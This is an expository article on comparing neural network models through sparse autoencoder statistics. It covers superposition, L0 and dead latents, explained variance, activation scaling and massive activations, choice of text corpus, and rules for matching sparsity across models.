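# Comparing models by the statistics of their sparse autoencoders

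## Sparse autoencoders and what their statistics can say about a model

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list at each layer, often thousands of numbers long, and a single number seldom means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rebuild each list from a few active units in a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found units for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 strings (binary data written as text).

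An SAE also yields summary numbers: how many units fire on a typical input, how many never fire, and how closely the rebuilt list matches the original. If we train one SAE on each of two models, a gap between these numbers may not reflect a difference inside the models.

Researchers can compare several kinds of model pair this way. One kind is a standard model and an adversarially trained one, whose training included inputs altered to make it err. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compared such pairs by "effective features", a count that weights each unit by its share of the total activation. Another is a base model and its fine-tuned version, compared to find out what further training on narrower data changed. Comparing two checkpoints, saved at different points in one training run, can show when something appeared. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes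 Bilingual* (2025) uses SAEs to trace how a language model comes to handle two languages. The two models can also differ in architecture. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) applied one SAE recipe to the language model GPT-2 and to AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins.

### Superposition

An SAE's dictionary usually has more units than the layer has dimensions, because researchers hypothesize that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations, and uses "superposition" to mean representing more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right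 angles to one another. If there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

The overlap causes few errors when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first adds 1 to a single number h, and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second makes a mistake only when both are on, because they then cancel to zero. At p = 0.01 that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder never recovers more than half of the variance, however rare the features are. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, at angles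 of 120 degrees. Recovery is exact as long as only one is active at a time, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from none being active.

Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition has been shown directly in small networks built to study it. But nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so an SAE's dictionary is an estimate that can't be checked against them.

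### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

Write x for the activations at one layer on one input. The encoder computes how strongly each unit of the dictionary responds:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are called latents, to keep them apart from the features they may or may not capture (many papers use "feature" for both). The decoder gives each latent a direction in activation space, scales the direction by the latent's activation, and adds everything up:

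x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a coefficient λ, the sparsity penalty, times the L1 norm of z, which is the sum of the latent activations. A higher λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse.

In a small example, a layer has two dimensions and a dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, then subtracts 1 from each of the first three responses and 5 from the fourth. The decoder has no bias. The input (4, 3) produces raw responses of 4, 3, −4.8 and 1.4. The subtraction turns them into 3, 2, −5.8 and −3.6, and the ReLU turns those into 3, 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (3, 2).

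So the rebuilt activation falls short by 1 in each coordinate. With λ = 2, this gives a lower loss than an exact copy would. The squared error is 2 and the penalty is 2 × 5 = 10, for a loss of 12, whereas an exact copy would need latent activations of 4 and 3, for a penalty of 2 × 7 = 14. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists this shrinking of activations toward zero among the drawbacks of the L1 penalty. The balance between error and penalty also depends on the scale of the activations, since the squared error grows with the square of the scale and the penalty only in proportion to it.

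Gao and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone. For the input (4, 3), with nothing subtracted, k = 2 keeps the responses 4 and 3 and rebuilds the input exactly, while k = 1 keeps only the 4 and returns (4, 0). Because k is chosen before training, equal sparsity in two TopK SAEs is not evidence that their models are similarly sparse.

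### The basic statistics

Running the four-latent SAE with its subtractions on five inputs gives this table.

| Input | Activations x | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Rebuilt x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| C | (4, 3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | (3, 2) |
| D | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| E | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |

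*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines L0 as the average number of latents active on an input. The rows have 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 active latents, so L0 is 6/5 = 1.2.

A latent's activation density is the share of inputs on which it fires. The four latents have densities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Densities always add up to the L0, here 1.2, because both calculations count the same nonzero cells. Mean density is therefore L0 divided by the number of latents (here 0.3), so a paper that reports a difference in both is reporting the same fact twice. Averaging over only the alive latents can mislead, because it gives 1.2/3 = 0.4, a higher density from the same firing.

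An alive latent is one that fires above a chosen rate on a chosen sample; the others are dead. Three of the four latents here are alive. On real data, the count depends heavily on the chosen rate. Of the 4,096 latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 fired on none of 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million, so the dictionary has 3,928 alive latents if only the first group is counted as dead and 3,636 if both are. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. The threshold for an "almost dead" latent is a density of 10⁻⁵ in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) and 10⁻⁷ in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a TopK SAE used 99.3% of its latents at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% of them fell below a stricter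 threshold of use.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it as 1 minus the variance of the residual x − x̂ divided by the variance of x, with both variances summed over the coordinates. In the table, the activations have variances of 7.2 and 8, which sum to 15.2. The residuals have variances of about 0.39 and 0.53, which sum to about 0.93, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.93/15.2, or about 0.94.

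Gao and colleagues instead divide the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. For the table, this ratio is 1.2/15.2, which leaves 0.92 explained. The two results differ because the toy SAE's reconstructions fall short on average, and the mean squared error includes this average shortfall, which the variance leaves out. Two papers' results can therefore differ by 0.02 solely because they use different formulas.

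### Model, text, recipe and seed

Each of these numbers depends on the model, the text or images run through it, the recipe for the SAE, and the random seed. A difference in the numbers reflects a difference between two models only if the other three factors are the same for both or their effect is small enough to ignore.

The text affects the statistics even in the toy table, where removing input D makes latent 3 dead without any change to the model or the SAE. Bricken and colleagues note more generally that dictionary learning mixes properties of the data with properties of the model. *From Activation to Intervention* provides a real example with SAEs on two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the count of dead latents is 1 for DINOv3 and 78 for SigLIP 2. On the much broader ImageNet, the counts are 55 and 231. SigLIP 2 has more dead latents on both datasets,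 but the ratio falls from 78 to about four. The paper also notes that the ImageNet SAEs are less optimised because that dataset has more tokens, so some of the change may come from training rather than the images.

By recipe I mean everything the experimenter decides about the SAE, above all its type, its dictionary size and its sparsity.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the effect of dictionary size with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can assign one latent to each colour and each shape, six in all, so a blue square activates two latents. A larger SAE can assign one latent to each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates one. The number of latents rises from six to nine and L0 falls from 2 to 1, even though the network is the same.

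Sparsity settings affect what the latents represent as well as how many fire. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on an average input. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent blended several features, and with an L0 of 18, some latents were correct but others were mixtures.

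Changing only the random seed can change an SAE's dictionary while leaving its summary statistics almost the same, so stable statistics are weak evidence of a stable dictionary. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard deviation of explained variance across seeds is only about 0.001. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differ only in their seed and finds latents in one that have no counterpart in any other. The share of latents with a counterpart falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly finds that individual latents kept becoming more reproducible with more training data, on a different schedule from reconstruction and the other functional metrics.

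The model being studied also has a random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their seed, trained an SAE on each, and matched each latent to the most similar one in the other SAE. The median correlation between matched activations was 0.72, well above the 0.46 for neurons. Even so, the latents of two models that differ only in their seed could still differ considerably.

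### Four claims of rising strength

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a single feature into six levels, from "some decoder can read it" up to an account that predicts the network's behaviour in situations the account was not fitted to. Four levels are enough for claims about a difference between two models. From weakest to strongest, they are that the statistics differ, that the activations differ in how well they compress sparsely, that the models represent different features, and that the models compute differently.

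Saying that two models' autoencoder statistics differ is a claim about the output of a procedure. Supporting it requires the same text and recipe for both models, several seeds, and a gap larger than the spread between seeds. If that spread is 0.001, a gap of 0.01 in explained variance is easily large enough, but it might still reflect only a difference in scale.

Claiming that one model's activations compress better than another's requires showing lower error at the same L0 and dictionary size, across a range of both, and showing that the advantage remains after removing differences in mean and scale. Gao and colleagues found roughly this kind of result in a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error.

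The comparison of GPT-2 with AlphaFold3 shows how a large gap can fail here. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3. The cause was the mean of the activations. A latent's response to an input splits into a constant part, the product of its encoder weights w with the mean activation μ, and a part that varies with the input:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

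If the mean is large compared with the variation, the constant part mostly determines whether a latent activates. Latents that point away from the mean stay below zero on every input, as latent 4 does in the toy table. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that at the start of training the ReLU keeps a share Φ(−C/γ) of the latents at zero on every input, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. This share is one in 100,000 at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. In a TopK SAE, many more latents stay at zero because they must also compete for the k places.

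Subtracting the mean before training cut the dead latents at initialisation on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. The gap between the two models therefore reflected an offset in their activations, not how many features either model has.

To show that two models have different features, a researcher would have to examine the latents themselves. This means matching latents between the two dictionaries, checking that the unmatched ones reappear when the dictionaries are retrained with new seeds, and then looking for the supposedly missing feature in the other model independently, for example with a classifier trained to detect it. (Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on both models at once, do the matching during training.) High explained variance is not a substitute for these checks. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions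 in 100 dimensions. The SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. It is especially hard to show that a feature is absent, because a classifier can miss one that is present. In the example of two features in one dimension, a linear classifier does poorly on a feature that a nonlinear decoder reads almost perfectly.

Even a well-supported difference in features would not settle whether the models compute differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. For example, multiplying one hidden dimension by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the output unchanged but changes the activations that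 an SAE would train on. However, Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to noise in their parameters have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

A trained model can also have a tidy representation and make little use of it. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week in a clean circle, but Shi and colleagues note that it answers only 8 of 49 test prompts about days correctly. Evidence about computation has to come from interventions, in which the researcher removes or amplifies the same feature in both models and compares the effects on their outputs. These comparisons still need some care. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, one from each of their two transformers, that fire on the same abbreviations of a journal's name. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary as a whole correlate negatively. Both strongly promote the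 full stop that comes next, and the disagreement lies in small effects on tokens that were already implausible, where training may have put no pressure on the models to be accurate.

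## Giving both models the same inputs and the same activation scale

If two models' activations differ only by a constant factor, sparse autoencoders trained on them with the same L1-penalised recipe can still have different statistics. The choice of input text can also create or hide a difference between two models.

### How scale changes the penalty

Suppose one model's activations are another's multiplied by α. Take any SAE for the first model, multiply its biases by α and leave its weights alone. Every latent activation and every reconstruction then grows by α as well, and the loss becomes

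‖αx − αx̂‖² + λ‖αz‖₁ = α²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/α)‖z‖₁)

The leading factor of α² does not change which SAE is best. The optimum for the scaled activations at penalty λ is therefore the optimum for the original activations at penalty λ/α. When α = 2, using the same λ halves the effective penalty.

This argument requires decoder directions of fixed length. Otherwise, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* points out, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

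The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate if the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each latent then has its own coefficient c, the component of the activation vector along its direction, and its best activation z minimises (c − z)² + λz. The solution is z = c − λ/2 if c exceeds λ/2, and zero otherwise.

Let λ = 2, so that a latent fires when c is above 1, and let the coefficients follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The share above 1 is e^(−1/m), which is 37% for a mean of 1 and 61% for a mean of 2. With 100 such latents, doubling the activations raises L0 from 37 to 61. Explained variance, calculated from the variance of the residual, rises from 87% to 97%. The two models' coefficients differ only in scale, but the model with doubled activations appears to use more features and to suit the SAE better. Setting λ to 4 for that model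 restores the original values.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how a paper writes its loss. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the L1 term. Dividing the error by the layer's width n has the same effect as multiplying λ by n, so a layer twice as wide gets twice the penalty. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also averages the sparsity term, over 8,192 latents. If its mean squared error averages over all 768 dimensions, its λ of 1 is equivalent to 768/8,192, or about 0.09, in the summed loss above. Doubling the number of latents would halve that value.

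### What each normalisation equalises

| Step | Equalises | Leaves different | Angles between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar per model | Average norm | Mean offset, spread across dimensions and tokens | Unchanged |
| Centring | Mean activation | Scale, spread across dimensions and tokens | Unchanged |
| Standardising each dimension | Mean and variance of every dimension | Correlations between dimensions | Changed |
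| Whitening | Means, variances and correlations | Structure beyond the covariance, including sparsity | Changed |

Each model's activations can be rescaled by a single constant. Anthropic chooses the constant that makes the average norm over the whole dataset √n, so that λ is comparable across transformers of different sizes. In *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) instead set the mean squared norm to 1. They found that raw norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

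The choice between these conventions is only a change of units when two models have the same width, but it matters when their widths differ. If k latents are equally active and their directions are orthogonal, each has a coefficient of √(n/k) under Anthropic's convention and √(1/k) under the other. At the same k, the coefficients in a layer 3,072 wide are twice as large as those in a layer 768 wide under Anthropic's convention, but the same size under the other. The same λ therefore cannot be equally severe for both widths under both conventions.

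A common scale also doesn't guarantee a common L0. In Anthropic's results for small models, where every autoencoder has 131,072 latents and λ = 5, L0 is 39 for the MLP (the feed-forward part) of a one-layer transformer and 70 for an MLP in a four-layer one. Anthropic also warns that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

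**Centring.** Subtracting the mean removes the offset that caused AlphaFold3's dead latents. This should be done before scaling, because a large mean otherwise accounts for most of the norm. AlphaFold3's ratio of mean to spread, γ, is about 15, so scaling its uncentred activations to a mean squared norm of 1 leaves the variation with a root-mean-square size of only 0.07. For a model with a ratio of 1, it would be 0.71. If the decoder's bias then absorbs the mean, the same λ weighs about eleven times as heavily on AlphaFold3's variation as on the other model's.

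Standardising activations by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation stops a few large dimensions from dominating the error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) standardised the activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier, for a similar reason. But standardising also changes the angles between features. Suppose a layer's first dimension has a standard deviation of 4 and its second has a standard deviation of 1. Two features at right angles, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), will then point along (0.15, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.6) after division, about 151 degrees apart. If two models have different standard deviations, standardising will alter the overlaps between features differently in each model.

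**Whitening.** This goes further, by rotating the activations onto their principal axes (the uncorrelated directions of variation) and rescaling each axis to a variance of 1. With the covariance matrix written as Σ = EDEᵀ, where E holds the axes and D their variances, the transformation is

x_white = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Average explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.772 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs, while the accuracy of classifiers that read a single latent rose by about 0.055 for both types. A drop of 0.04 from preprocessing alone is large enough to be mistaken for a difference between models.

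Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may waste SAE capacity on noise, since it gives every direction equal importance. Whitening is also a problem for comparisons. If one model concentrates its variance in a few directions and the other spreads it widely, whitening removes that difference before the activations reach the SAE.

Their version doesn't remove the scale problem either, so a scalar normalisation is still necessary. It applies the sparsity penalty in the whitened space but measures the squared error after converting back to the original space. Multiplying the activations by α leaves the whitened input unchanged but multiplies the error by α², so the effective penalty becomes λ/α².

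For most comparisons, centring the activations and then multiplying them by a single scalar is the better default, because the scaling preserves the angles. Standardised or whitened results can then show whether a gap between the models depends on a few high-variance directions.

### TopK and JumpReLU

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so rescaling the activations doesn't change the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. Multiplying both the activations and the SAE's biases by α preserves the ranking of the latents and multiplies the loss by α², so the best SAE for the rescaled activations is the original with its biases multiplied by α. Training can still differ, since an optimiser with a fixed step size needs longer to reach larger biases.

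JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, give each latent a learned threshold. They pass a response unchanged above it and set it to zero below. Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, which doesn't grow with the activations. Scaling the activations by α therefore has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient from λ to λ/α², so doubling them quarters it. In the earlier example with directions at right angles, dropping a latent adds c² to the loss and keeping it adds λ, so the latent fires when c exceeds √λ.

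The count has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximation within a narrow window around each threshold. The right width for this window, called the bandwidth, also depends on the activation scale. Lieberum and colleagues chose 0.001 for activations with a mean squared norm of 1. They report that if the bandwidth is too small, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE isn't sparse. The same bandwidth could be too small for a model with much larger activations, which would then get a dense SAE.

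Changing λ alone cannot correct for a difference in activation scale under the penalty used in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). With decoder directions of length 1, each latent activation f adds λ·tanh(4f) to the loss. An activation of 0.1 gets 38% of the maximum penalty and an activation of 1 gets almost all of it. The penalty therefore acts like L1 on small activations and like a count of active latents on large ones, and scaling the data moves latents from one range to the other.

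### Tokens with extreme norms

A single scalar works poorly when a few tokens have norms far above the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found such tokens in many language models. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest single activation is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Its extreme values occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

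If the first token in a sequence of 1,024 has a norm of 100 and the others have a norm of 1, the mean squared norm is 10.8. Scaling it to 1 shrinks the ordinary tokens by a factor of 3.3, which makes the same λ 3.3 times as severe for them as in a model without the extreme token. Scaling by the average norm, as Anthropic does, shrinks them by only about 10%, which is a good reason to prefer it when extreme tokens remain in the data.

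The first token also distorts explained variance. It supplies about 91% of the total squared norm in this example, and one latent devoted to it could account for nearly all of that. An SAE could therefore score 0.9 while reconstructing almost nothing of the other 1,023 tokens. TopK SAEs have the same problem because they also train on squared error.

Standardising creates a different problem. A value of 2,557 at one token in 1,024 gives its dimension a standard deviation of about 80. Dividing by that reduces an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.0025, so the information that dimension carried on ordinary tokens almost disappears.

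These values are nearly constant across inputs, and the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their mean left accuracy at 69%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that the normalisation inside the transformer turns the tokens with these values into almost identical vectors before they reach the attention layers. Leaving these tokens out of an SAE's training data therefore omits a component the model needs but loses little information about the text.

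The extreme tokens may differ between the two models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, examined three pairs of models on the same 100,000 tokens and found that extreme tokens make up less than 0.3% of the total in every model. In the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, all of them are the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. In the chat version, only 29% are, and the other 71% fall within the first ten positions. Dropping the marker would therefore remove all the extreme tokens from the base model's data but leave most of the chat model's in place. A fairer rule is to drop a position from both datasets if it is extreme in either model.

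Leaving the marker out of the input can also change the size of a model's activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B without the marker. In Gemma 3 models, they persisted but were much smaller. All these models predicted text worse when the marker was missing. Lieberum and colleagues keep the marker in the model's input but discard its activations rather than train SAEs on them.

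Activation norms can change without an obvious change in what a model does. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes V-scale, a modification that weakens part of the gradient during training. V-scale suppresses massive activations, but the model still directs a large share of its attention to the same kind of uninformative early token. The paper also reports that massive activations grow over training, so two checkpoints of one model may need different scalars.

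*ScopeSAE* (2026) normalises each token separately, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, so no token can dominate through its norm. However, this also removes the norm from the SAE's input, so if a model encodes a feature's strength in the overall size of the vector, the SAE would lose that signal.

### Which text to use

The same text can be typical for one model and unusual for the other. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs for base and chat models on the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. When they ran their Mistral SAEs on instructions and the chat model's answers, both SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than on the Pile.

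The text an SAE is trained on also affects which latents it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the direction in the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat that governs refusal. SAEs trained on the Pile could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents, while SAEs trained on chat data did better and yielded more relevant latents for steering refusals. The chat model has this direction regardless of the SAE's training text, so a comparison on web text alone could miss a difference that fine-tuning made.

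A latent's density depends on the mix of sources in the sample. If a latent fires on 5% of chat tokens and 0.01% of web tokens, its density is about 0.5% in a sample that is one-tenth chat and about 2.5% in one that is half chat. Reconstruction quality also varies by source. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much Gemma 2's predictions worsened when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. Predictions worsened least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The researchers suggest that the Europarl result was poor because the training text was mostly English.

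Even document length matters. In Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens, so a sample of short documents would make an SAE look better than a sample of long ones would.

Researchers have chosen the sample in several ways. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues kept the base model's documents and added the markers that open the user's and the model's turns. They left out the user marker's activations, which have much larger norms and are the same in every document. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for base Gemma 3 models on pretraining text, then fine-tuned them on answers the instruction-tuned models had generated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used the same mixture of web and chat data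 for both models, and noted that the chat model's activations had larger norms.

Using a different text sample for each model makes sense when the SAEs are meant for studying each model in its normal use. It works poorly for comparing statistics, because the differences then reflect both the change of model and the change of text. Suppose the base model has an L0 of 60 on web text and 80 on chat, and the chat model has an L0 of 65 on web text and 85 on chat. Measuring the base model on web text and the chat model on chat gives a gap of 25, but 20 of that comes from the difference in text. The gap is only 5 when both models are measured on the same text.

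The shared sample needs to include text typical of each model, with results reported separately for each source. If the gap between the models varies by source, a pooled average would depend on how much text comes from each. Models with different tokenizers need one more adjustment, because a token covers a different amount of text in each model, so their L0 values per token are not directly comparable.

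### Checks to report

A comparison should report the mean, median and highest percentiles of both models' activation norms, before and after scaling. The ratio between the raw norms shows how unequally the same λ would have affected the two models without scaling. A mean far above the median suggests that a few tokens have very large norms. It also helps to multiply one model's raw activations by 2 and repeat the whole procedure, including normalisation. If the statistics change by more than rounding error, some part of the procedure still depends on scale.

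The main results should be repeated with the extreme tokens excluded before the scalar is computed and the SAE is trained. Removing them only at evaluation is too late, because they affect both of those steps. The rerun should report the norm threshold, which tokens were removed from each model, and what share of the data they made up. If a gap between the models disappears in the rerun, it came from a fraction of a percent of the data.

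Finally, the comparison needs a second corpus, with different sources but the same document lengths and formatting. Running the existing SAEs on it tests whether the statistics hold on new text. Training new SAEs on it also tests whether the choice of corpus determines which latents an SAE learns. If the models' ranking reverses on the second corpus, the result describes how they respond to particular text, and researchers should name that text when they report it.

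## Setting sparsity: equal penalty, equal L0 or equal reconstruction error

Once two models share their text and activation scale, the researcher still has to decide how sparse each SAE should be. There are four common ways to match the two SAEs. Because the researcher chooses which quantities to make equal, only the quantities left free can count as differences between the models.

| Rule | Setting | Free to differ |
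|---|---|---|
| Equal λ | The price of activation | L0, reconstruction error, model's loss |
| Equal L0 | The average number of active latents | Reconstruction error, model's loss |
| Equal explained variance | Reconstruction error | L0, model's loss |
| Equal loss after replacement | Damage to the model's predictions | L0, reconstruction error |

### Equal penalty

If the penalty counts active latents, as in a JumpReLU SAE, activating one more latent is worthwhile only if it lowers the error by more than λ. With equal λ, both SAEs stop where their curves of error against L0 have the same slope, so L0 depends on how steep the curve is, not how low it is. If one model's activations contain extra noise that no latent can capture, the noise raises the error by the same amount at every L0 and doesn't change the L0 that a given λ leads to. A lower L0 under equal λ means that the error reduction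 from an extra latent falls below λ after fewer latents. It doesn't show that the model has fewer active features, and it is even weaker evidence of that if the activations differ in scale.

The result is easiest to interpret when one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error, but even then the two SAEs need the same training. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. The first is the released Gemma Scope set. The second is that set fine-tuned on the base model's activations for the detection data. For the third, the model itself was fine-tuned to detect AI-written text, and the SAEs were then fine-tuned on its activations for the same data. Comparing the first set with the third would mix the change of model with the change of SAE training, so it is fairer to compare the two fine-tuned sets.

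### Equal L0

In a TopK SAE, L0 is a setting, so it cannot be evidence about the model. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares SAE types at a target L0 of 380 and reports 380.000 ± 0.000 for TopK. BatchTopK fixes only the average L0, so which inputs get more latents is still a finding. Both models also need the same type of SAE. In the same comparison, at almost the same L0, explained variance was 0.970 for TopK and 0.986 for JumpReLU, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference between models if each used a different type.

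SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty reach a given L0 only if the penalty is tuned. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches its target. Gao and colleagues instead interpolated linearly between the results of trained SAEs on logarithmic axes.

Fixing L0 leaves reconstruction error as the quantity to compare, but several properties of a model can affect it. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known features, normally in 768 dimensions. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions lowered explained variance for most types of SAE. Making the features more correlated raised it, although the latents became slightly worse detectors of the true features. A higher explained variance at the same L0 could therefore mean that a model's features overlap less or that they occur together more often.

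### Equal explained variance

To compare models at equal reconstruction error, the researcher fixes the error and then measures how many active latents each model needs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the first step, choosing settings that bring explained variance closest to 90% on each of three language models. L0 is then a legitimate finding even for TopK SAEs, where the researcher sets k, because the smallest k that reaches 90% has to be measured.

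The weak point is explained variance itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which massive activations put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, then

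unexplained share outside it ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

where w is the direction's share of the variance. They measured w as 0.970 for GPT-2 and 0.781 for Gemma-2-2B. If a researcher matched SAEs for these two models at 99% explained variance, the GPT-2 SAE would miss about 33% of the remaining variance and the Gemma SAE about 4.6%.

A better target is the error outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also suggest removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. Dropping the first token is sometimes enough. This cut the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

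### Equal loss after replacement

A researcher can also match the SAEs on how much the model's loss rises when their reconstructions replace the real activations. This measure gives more weight to the parts of the activations that the model uses, and little to large directions that hardly affect its output.

Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the original loss. This scale can make an SAE look much better than it is. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The scale also differs between models. If zeroing a layer raises one model's loss by 8 and another's by 2, an SAE that recovers 98% raises the loss by 0.16 in the first and 0.04 in the second. It is safer to match the rise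 itself, and to report how much zeroing the layer raises each model's loss.

SAEs with equal reconstruction error can still differ in how much they increase the model's loss. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other types at the same L0 and reconstruction error.

### Some values of L0 give the wrong latents

All four rules leave the sparsity level open, since a researcher can match two SAEs at an L0 of 20 or of 200. *Sparse but Wrong*, an earlier paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argues that the level is not a free choice. In its toy model, an average of 11 features are active, so the true L0 is 11. SAEs with an L0 of 5 blended features in every latent, and SAEs with an L0 of 18 blended them in some latents.

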